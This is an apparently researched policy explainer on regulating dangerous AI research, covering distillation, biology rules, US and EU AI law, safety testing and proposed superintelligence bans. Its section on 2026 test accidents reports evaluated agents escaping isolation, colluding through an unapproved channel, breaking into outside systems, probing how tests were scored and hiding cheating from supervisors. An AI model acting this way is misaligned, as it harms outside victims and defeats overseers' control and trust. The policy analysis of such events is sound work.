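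A useful version would also need a third model, trained on answers from the best open-weight teacher. Sokhansanj asks whether open-weight models can already provide the same benefit, and if they can, cutting off access to Claude would achieve little. Suppose the three students scored as follows on a test of hacking skill:

| Student's training data | Score if open teachers are good | Score if open teachers are poor |
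|---|---|---|
| No distilled answers | 40 | 43 − 3 = 40 |
| Answers from an open-weight model | 52 | 43 |
| Answers from a closed frontier model | 55 | 55 |

Distilling the closed model adds 15 points in both cases. Blocking access to it would remove only 3 points in the first case, because the company could switch to an open-weight teacher, but 12 points in the second. The comparison could still understate the long-term effect of distillation, since the open-weight teacher may itself have learned from closed models.

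A small pilot would be cheap. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fine-tuning a model with ten billion weights on 150 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $12,500 in chip time, not counting the cost of the answers. A small model might not show what would happen at the frontier, so researchers would have to repeat the test at several sizes to see whether the gap grew. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could study the question. If Anthropic kept the exchanges attributed to the three companies, it could help by giving them to the center.

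CNAS argues that the government can't wait for complete information. That is a fair reason to act now against people who sell fake accounts, since the case against them doesn't depend on how much the student model learned. Sanctions on anyone who trains on a model's answers are harder to justify until somebody has measured the gap. A large gap in dangerous skills such as hacking would make the case for them much stronger. If the gap were small, the main remaining complaint would be that competitors had saved money at Anthropic's expense, which is a matter for its contracts.

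## What dangerous capability research is restricted today?

Neither the American state laws nor the EU AI Act forbids developers from making a model more dangerous in order to study it. They mostly regulate how the developer manages the risk and what it does with the model afterwards. People who want stricter rules often point to biology, where the US government has stopped funding comparable research.

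### The rules on dangerous biology

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the best-known example, teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. Such work may show which mutations public health officials should watch for. It also creates a virus that could escape and instructions that someone else could follow.

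On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. A 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order allowed 120 days to replace that policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

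The new policy is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Research with a biological agent counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
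- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The executive order had covered only research that sought or achieved one of the outcomes. The policy adds "substantial risk", so a scientist cannot escape the definition by saying the result was unintended.

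Federal money may not pay for research that meets the definition. Research that might meet it can still get a grant, after a review to make sure that it won't:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could fall under the definition.
2. If it could, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to plan changes that keep the project out of the banned category.
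3. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. If the project later seems to meet the definition anyway, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials. Its independence therefore depends mainly on a ban on conflicts of interest.

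The system doesn't seem to be working yet. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the review body and detailed guidance exist. The policy's deadlines for these were 18 October and 17 November, but neither the body nor the guidance appears to have been announced by early December.

### Objections to the definition

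Microbiologists object that the definition is too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warns that stopping research in several of the listed categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training.

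Experience with the executive order supports part of this objection. In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research condemned the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's breadth. He argues that it is right to judge each project by its risk, because no list of pathogens could anticipate everything biologists might try. But a risk-based rule requires reviewers to agree on what is risky. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for applying the definition. Without them, two committees could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

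### Private and computer-only research

The ban is a condition on federal money, so it doesn't bind a company that pays for its own experiments. The US Government admits in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute. The executive order called for a strategy on privately funded work by about 1 November 2025, including a proposal for any missing legal powers. The July policy leaves a working group to "explore" the matter.

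Private work is still subject to some rules. A university that receives federal life-science grants must look for dangerous research in its laboratories, whoever funds it, and report it every year. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to stop such work but doesn't require it to. Separate federal regulations restrict who may hold listed pathogens, and these apply to private laboratories too.

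The policy treats research done entirely on a computer more leniently. A scientist with a federal grant may use software to design a new form of virus, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. If the scientist proposes to build the virus, the ordinary rules apply. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

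The policy doesn't explain this choice. One likely reason is that it defines the research it covers as work with a biological agent, and a computer file cannot infect anyone. Another is that the same software can help design vaccines. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

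The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the policy counts dangerous information among the harms that research can cause. A published design could be dangerous before anyone builds it. Leaving design unrestricted also makes later checks more important, especially those by companies that make DNA to order. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require those companies to screen their orders and keep records.

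The biology policy would not normally prohibit an AI company from training a language model to give the most dangerous advice it can about pathogens, even if the company had a federal grant for the work, because the research is done only on computers.

### What SB 1047 exempted

California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to restricting AI research than the state laws that followed it. The bill would have barred developers from using a covered model, or making one available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. But it would have exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model and use to comply with the law.

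The ban would therefore have allowed the developer to train a model that turned out to be extremely dangerous and to test how dangerous it was, but not to sell it while the risk remained unreasonable.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If Northlake, the hypothetical developer with the 90 per cent line, had tested a dangerous model and also let its engineers use it to write software, the software work would not have been exempt. On the most natural reading, using the model to help build its successor would not have been exempt either, because the exemption refers only to training and evaluating the covered model.

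The bill's duties on security, shutdown and testing, which began before training, would still have applied to exempt research. The bill did not define "reasonable evaluation", so a regulator or court would have had to decide whether a test with poor containment qualified.

### What the EU excludes, and when the exclusion ends

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research, both reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also includes prototyping in the second exclusion.

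The first exclusion could cover a university model built only to study how neural networks learn, but not a general chatbot that biologists use, because science is not the chatbot's sole purpose. The second does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it does not exempt a company from its duties once the product is on the market.

Providers of the most powerful models also have some duties during development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. They may proceed with development only if they judge the risk acceptable.

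That commitment is the closest thing in force to a limit on dangerous AI research. It is voluntary, and the company makes the judgement, which the AI Office can challenge. It also depends on the level of risk, so a signatory could create a dangerous model for a test if it could show that the containment was good enough.

### Models used only inside the company

Research and ordinary business are hard to separate in a company that uses its newest model to write code, analyse experiments and train the next model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo. A company could also never release a model and still use it internally every day.

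California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The law does not require a developer to stop using a model if an assessment turns out badly, unless the developer's own framework says so.

The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model "on the market". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes building the model into the provider's own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. According to the text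 reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, such models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

Because this text is only a recital, a company could still dispute this reading. Pistillo, who works for the AI testing group Apollo Research, replies that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act could then cover a weak, specialised system that a company used in its own offices but not the more capable models it used for AI research. The Act also defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", so a model that stayed on servers in California and had only Californian users might fall outside it.

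A company could also argue that using a model to automate AI research is "scientific research". Pistillo assesses this argument by comparison with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at developing a product. Scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research may run at full factory scale. By analogy, a small experiment on an isolated server would be scientific research, but using thousands of AI agents to improve a company's next commercial model would not. The comparison is sensible, though no court has adopted it and the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

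| Instrument | Research before release | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Exempt from the ban on unreasonable risk, but subject to duties on security, shutdown and testing | Banned if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53 | No ban | The developer must assess the risk and report summaries to the state |
| EU AI Act | Mostly excluded, except for testing in real-world conditions | Probably covered for systemic-risk models, but disputed |
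| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | May proceed only if the provider judges the risk acceptable | The same |

### What customers may not research

Contracts restrict customers more than any of these laws restrict developers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to develop biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer systems without permission. Both companies enforce these policies with filters that block requests, and both can close accounts.

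Such rules inevitably restrict some legitimate work. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to ask how a virus evades the immune system, and a security engineer testing a network may need to ask how to attack it. Their requests can be worded exactly like a criminal's. An independent tester who tries to get weapons advice out of a model to check its safeguards may also break the policy unless the company has authorised the test.

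Developers have responded with vetted access, sometimes called trusted access. They check who the customer is and what the work is for, then loosen some of the filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5, described earlier, had some safeguards lifted.

Governments have begun to rely on these arrangements. The United Kingdom is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, and the government is adding £100 million.

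Vetted access is better than giving every customer the same filters, because the danger depends heavily on who is asking. But the developer decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to prove its legitimacy than a national institute would. The policies also bind only customers, not the developer's own staff, and people can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves without applying for vetted access.

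### When safety testing creates the danger

To measure what a model could do for an attacker, a tester may have to remove its refusals, give it useful tools and perhaps train it on the dangerous task. This makes the model more dangerous, and the resulting model looks the same as one an attacker would produce.

Such a test can go as far as deliberately weaponising a model, as OpenAI did in a 2025 study of its gpt-oss models. The researchers called this "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by trial and reward while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in which it could write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models, and found that the weaponised version still did worse than o3.

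The comparison mattered because o3 was below the level that OpenAI's framework classed as "High" risk in both fields. If the most dangerous version the researchers could make stayed below o3, an outsider with fewer resources would probably not make a more dangerous one. OpenAI took the result into account when it decided to publish the weights.

The best argument against a simple ban on creating dangerous models is that the company would have had to guess whether the weights were safe to publish, while anyone who later downloaded the model could have run the same experiment in secret.

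A failed attempt to bring out an ability shows only that these researchers did not find it with this method. Each test also leaves behind model weights with the safeguards deliberately removed, so these files accumulate at a company that runs many tests. SB 53's rule on securing unreleased weights sets no deadline for deleting versions made only for testing.

### The test accidents of 2026

In most worst-case biology tests, the model has to write text, while in cybersecurity tests it usually has to run programs and attack practice computers over a network. In 2026, several of these cybersecurity tests affected unrelated computers.

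Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly a way to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

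On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations, the earliest case in April, during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. One of the models had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. Both companies later paused some of their training or testing.

In both sets of accidents, the companies wrongly believed that they had separated the tests from the outside world. OpenAI's agents were not properly separated from one another either, which matters because testers often assume that a problem in one run will stay there. When a model has tools, a mistake that would only spoil the results of a written test can harm people outside the test.

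### Which rules applied to the accidents?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. There were no reports of death or injury, so the accidents did not meet its definition of a reportable loss of control. They could still have fallen under the clause on models that deceive their developer, which excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. That exclusion probably would not have protected OpenAI, because its test was designed to measure hacking skill. It is much less clear whether the agents' unapproved messages amounted to deceiving the company.

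SB 1047 would have applied more easily. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill exempted "reasonable evaluation" from its ban on risky use but not from its reporting rule.

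In Europe, a company could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the tests because they were research before release. A regulator could reply that they became tests in real-world conditions once they reached real computers. The Act doesn't settle the question, because its drafters had in mind companies that test a system in the real world on purpose.

General law gives the victims some recourse, but it is also poorly suited to these cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and if a company wanted its agents to stay on a practice network, it is not clear that it intended them to enter anyone else's network. A victim could sue for negligence, but would have to show what a careful tester should have done, and no law yet sets a standard for isolating such tests.

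### How far the comparison with biology goes

The accidents have made the comparison with biology more popular. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, calls the accidents AI's version of "lab leaks". He wants the law to require companies to report such incidents, and federal rules on cyber threats to cover models that companies use only internally. He does not want to stop AI development the way the government stopped funding virus research.

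Accidents are a problem in both biology and AI research. Researchers in both fields may create something dangerous in order to defend against it, and they depend on containment that can fail. Both fields also have a dual-use problem, because the knowledge that helps a defender can help an attacker. In biology, people outside the project review such work before it begins, and this would make sense for some AI tests too.

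The method of enforcement is harder to apply to AI. The government can restrict academic biology by refusing to fund it, but a funding ban would hardly affect frontier developers, who pay for their own training runs and tests. Congress would have to pass a statute to bind them, and it still hasn't passed one for privately funded work on viruses, so the biology rule isn't a precedent for banning private AI research.

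Published model weights are also much easier to copy and alter than a virus. A laboratory can destroy its virus samples, and someone who wants to recreate the virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Restrictions on open-weight models are most useful before the weights are published, because stopping one company from making a dangerous version afterwards achieves little.

It is also easier to write a rule that singles out dangerous work in biology than in AI. Biologists disagree about borderline cases, but few would expect an ordinary study to make a virus more transmissible. In AI, a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at hacking too. If Congress copied the July policy and restricted any work with "a substantial risk" of improving a model's ability to attack computers, the rule would cover almost every frontier training run, including those meant only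 to produce a better programming assistant.

Congress could instead restrict only work that deliberately seeks a dangerous ability. That would exempt the programming assistant, but it would fall most heavily on safety testers, because they openly try to make a model dangerous. A developer whose model gained the same ability as a side effect of ordinary training could continue.

A narrower rule could avoid both problems if it were based on what a model can reach during a test. If the model's safeguards have been removed or weakened and it can run code or use a network, someone outside the project team should check that the test environment is isolated before the test starts. If the model reaches anything outside that environment, the company should have to stop the test and notify the authorities within 24 hours, as biologists with federal grants must do when a project becomes restricted research.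 Written tests of what a model knows would not need the outside check.

This rule would not require an agreed list of dangerous capabilities, which the AI field doesn't have. Reviews would take some time, and reviewers who understand how AI agents behave are scarce. A reviewer could also approve a set-up that later failed, since OpenAI's engineers presumably thought theirs was secure. But a second look by someone who isn't trying to finish the test is a precaution that takes little effort, and with a duty to report, Hugging Face would at least have learned sooner who was attacking it, provided OpenAI was watching closely enough to know.

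## Should the law ban research towards self-improving or superintelligent AI?

Some lawmakers and researchers want to ban certain AI systems, even if the laboratories building them never plan to release them. One target is superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. Another is self-improving AI, which helps build its own successor. That successor then helps build the next model, so progress might speed up with every round.

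A developer can automate its research gradually, first letting a model write the code for experiments, then letting it choose which experiments to run, and eventually letting it apply the results to the next model with little human review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds stronger evidence of progress in coding than in choosing experiments. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all of this work by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032.

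Nobody knows how much faster AI would then improve. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggest a recent acceleration, but that independent tests by Epoch AI showed none as of August 2026.

### What Sanders and Casar would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Under the ban, nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Training at that threshold costs about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier, so the pause would cover models well behind the frontier.

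The pause would freeze training and fine-tuning, and it would also stop companies from deploying unreleased covered systems. Read literally, the freeze would stop a hospital from fine-tuning a large open-weight model on medical notes. It would also stop a developer from retraining its model to fix a newly discovered safety flaw, unless the bill makes an exception.

The pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by approving weak rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department could also order a company to change or disable a dangerous system, or disconnect it from the internet.

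Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

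The sponsors' description of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The definition given earlier, from their 3 September summary, includes AI that only matches human performance or "can easily be modified" to do so. Their 23 September announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains" and doesn't mention modification. Both versions include the clause on disempowering humanity.

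The later wording is narrower. A model that matched a competent professional in many fields, but surpassed professionals in only a few, could meet the 3 September description but not the 23 September one.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Casar said in the September announcement that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans".

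### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, writes that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. A new agency would have to approve the activity even after federal safeguards existed.

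The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. It would also set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

Khanna would impose criminal penalties on employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, activity logs or containment systems. He would also punish people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The rule on safeguards could apply to a tester who removes a model's refusals in order to see how dangerous it is, so the final text would need an exception for authorised tests.

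### A treaty that restricts ideas as well as machines

Khanna consulted several AI safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce it.

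The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. It would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. The distilled model described earlier, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, would fall just below the 10²⁴ threshold.

A limit on computation weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI models. If three discoveries each halved the computation needed, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁴. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread one training run across many small sites. A treaty body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

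To verify the limits on training, governments would track AI chips and move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. At the speed used earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating, but a hundred could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks if someone worked out how to coordinate them.

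Inspectors would find it harder to verify the limits on research, because a mathematician can work on a training method without a data centre. The draft treaty relies on several imperfect methods, including interviews with researchers, auditors in some organisations, protection for whistle-blowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

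### Testing the definitions on three cases

Suppose a model writes most of the code at Northlake, the hypothetical developer from earlier. Northlake's engineers choose the projects and approve every change the model makes.

A court applying the 3 September description would first have to decide whose performance the model must match. Chatbots already on sale arguably match an average adult across a broad range of written tasks, but even Northlake's model, which writes better code than the company's own engineers, might fall short of the best specialist in each field.

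It is also unclear what counts as "easily". Connecting the model to a web browser might take an afternoon and greatly extend what it can do. Several months of further training would cost millions of dollars, but could still count as easy for a frontier developer, which does it routinely. Publishing the weights would also make the model easier for everyone else to modify, so the same file could become illegal because of who held it.

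A model could become illegal after its release if someone outside the company found a better way to connect it to tools. An engineer who couldn't have foreseen this would not have been reckless and should not go to prison, though the company might still have to withdraw the model.

Northlake's model is probably not superintelligent under the description of 23 September, because writing code is only one domain, but it could still have precursor characteristics. A coding model that edits the software that runs it is modifying its own functions in the ordinary sense of the words, and any model that can write a convincing phishing email has some capacity to deceive humans. The list of precursors could therefore cover many models that are far from superintelligent.

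The scope of Khanna's ban depends on what counts as a model improving itself. Northlake's model doesn't change while it writes code, but the code helps to produce a better successor. Northlake would be running a self-improving system if the law treated the successor as the same model, but it would fall outside a ban that covered only models acting on their own, because its engineers approve the changes. They may review those changes only briefly, since an engineer who approves 500 in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, on average.

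An **automated alignment researcher** is an AI system that looks for ways to make AI models do what their developers intend. Early versions exist. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent.

Suppose Northlake's system discovers a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably, and Northlake uses the method on the system itself. The system becomes safer because it obeys its operators more often. Following instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher, and it can now look for the next improvement. Khanna's ban would apply to this system more clearly than to the coding model, although many safety researchers hope to use such systems to keep more powerful AI under control.

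A university group writing a paper on training efficiency trains a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens and finds a way to halve the computation required. Its main run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and costs about $170 in chip time. The research doesn't involve an AI improving itself, and the Sanders and Casar threshold is tens of thousands of times more computation than the run uses.

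Both American proposals would regulate AI systems, so neither would normally apply to the paper. But once frontier developers adopt its method, they can stay within any legal computation threshold while doing a training run that would previously have needed twice as much computation. The MIRI draft would restrict the research for this reason.

In the United States, a ban on publishing the paper would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. Courts may therefore tolerate secrecy in an extreme case, but training efficiency is a much broader subject than bomb design, and companies study it to reduce their electricity costs.

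| Case | Sanders and Casar | Khanna | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes most of a laboratory's code | Possibly superintelligent under the wording of 3 September; may have precursor characteristics | Depends on whether human approval counts | Restricted if it works on better training methods |
| Automated alignment researcher | The same | Probably covered if developers use its methods on it, until the agency approves | Depends on how the treaty body classifies the research |
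| Paper on training efficiency | Not covered | Not covered | Restricted |

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban point out that training rewards behaviour that looks right, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and reliably predict what it will do in every new situation. MIRI's researchers argue that a system much more capable than humans could hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Safety rules usually improve after accidents, but an accident with such a system might leave no chance to improve them.

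Some people inside the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and he doesn't think anyone should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

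Supporters also cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and admitted to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes. The escape is good evidence that developers can lose control of today's models for a few days, but much weaker evidence for Scholz's forecast about future models.

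But the case for a ban doesn't depend on that forecast. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, far more than most safety laws are meant to prevent.

The same arithmetic can support the case against a ban. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Nobody can measure the probability of extinction or of these benefits, so the calculation can't settle the argument. The supporters' better point is that extinction is permanent, while a legislature can lift a ban that proves mistaken.

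Casar adds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. This only partly answers ITIF, because some of the benefits ITIF expects would come from the more capable systems that the bill would stop.

### Four objections to the bills

The three cases show how vague the definitions are. This matters more in criminal law, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't make clear what it forbids. Supporters can reply that many good laws use broad terms, that the new department would write detailed rules, and that only reckless people would face prison. These points are a fair defence of a licensing system, in which a company can ask for a decision before it acts, but they are less convincing for a permanent ban if the people at risk of prison cannot tell which systems it covers.

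A ban might also move development abroad. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take 2,500 H100s almost four months, and many countries could host a data centre of that size. According to Roll Call, some people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do the same with China. His bill would make such agreements a US policy goal and support them with export controls.

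Nuclear arms control offers some hope that rival countries could agree to limits on AI, but less that they could verify them. Inspectors could count missiles, but AI chips are harder to police because the same chip can be used for a lawful chatbot or an unlawful training run. Reagan also negotiated before disarming. If an American pause took effect only once China had accepted a comparable one, China would have more reason to sign, but the pause would not reduce the risk from American laboratories in the meantime.

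A ban could cover safety research. Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, but removing a capability usually means retraining the model, which the pause would forbid until the department was ready. Supporters can answer that the department or Khanna's agency could approve safety research. Congress would have to give someone that power from the first day, because otherwise nobody could approve the research during the pause.

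The last objection is that a ban would concentrate power. A president who wanted to reward friends would be tempted to use a department that can close a company and decide who may train a frontier model. A pause would also protect the companies already selling the best models, because their competitors couldn't release better ones.

Supporters reply that power may become concentrated without a ban. IFP describes how a company that automated its research might keep its best models for itself while the public had much weaker ones. That could give the company an advantage in business, cyber operations or persuasion. IFP accepts that this is speculative. Both dangers are real. The way to address the one a ban creates is to limit the department's powers, for instance with court review and fixed expiry dates.

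Some people who share the sponsors' fears have declined to support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Will companies stop by themselves?

A law would be less necessary if developers reliably stopped when their work became too dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

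The reasoning behind the change is defensible, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But the change also makes the commitment weakest when competitors are closest. A six-week pause would halve a three-month lead and put a company with a one-month lead behind.

Even so, developers stopped some of their work later that year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

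OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model, as described earlier.

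These decisions contradict Sanders's office, which claimed that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to act on their promises to pause, according to MeriTalk's report on the September announcement. OpenAI had held back some of its training by then. Abandoning a planned release is also costly for a company that competes for customers every month.

However, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped. The companies chose what to stop, and they will decide for themselves when it is safe to continue. Their behaviour shows that competition doesn't rule out a pause of several weeks, but it doesn't show that any of them would stop for a year while a competitor continued. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that it would not.

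### Building the power to slow down

Some people who doubt both a ban and voluntary promises want governments to prepare for a slowdown without ordering one yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

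IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which the government would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers with existing models, or research that makes models safer and society better able to withstand attacks.

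Suppose Northlake uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research and crosses a threshold. Under IFP's plan, it might move 30,000 of those chips to serving customers and to security research. Its customers would benefit immediately, and its remaining research could still progress faster than it does today. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and IFP lists which activities to cover as an open question. Self-improvement would therefore still be hard to define, although a bad definition would do less damage in an incentive scheme than in a criminal law.

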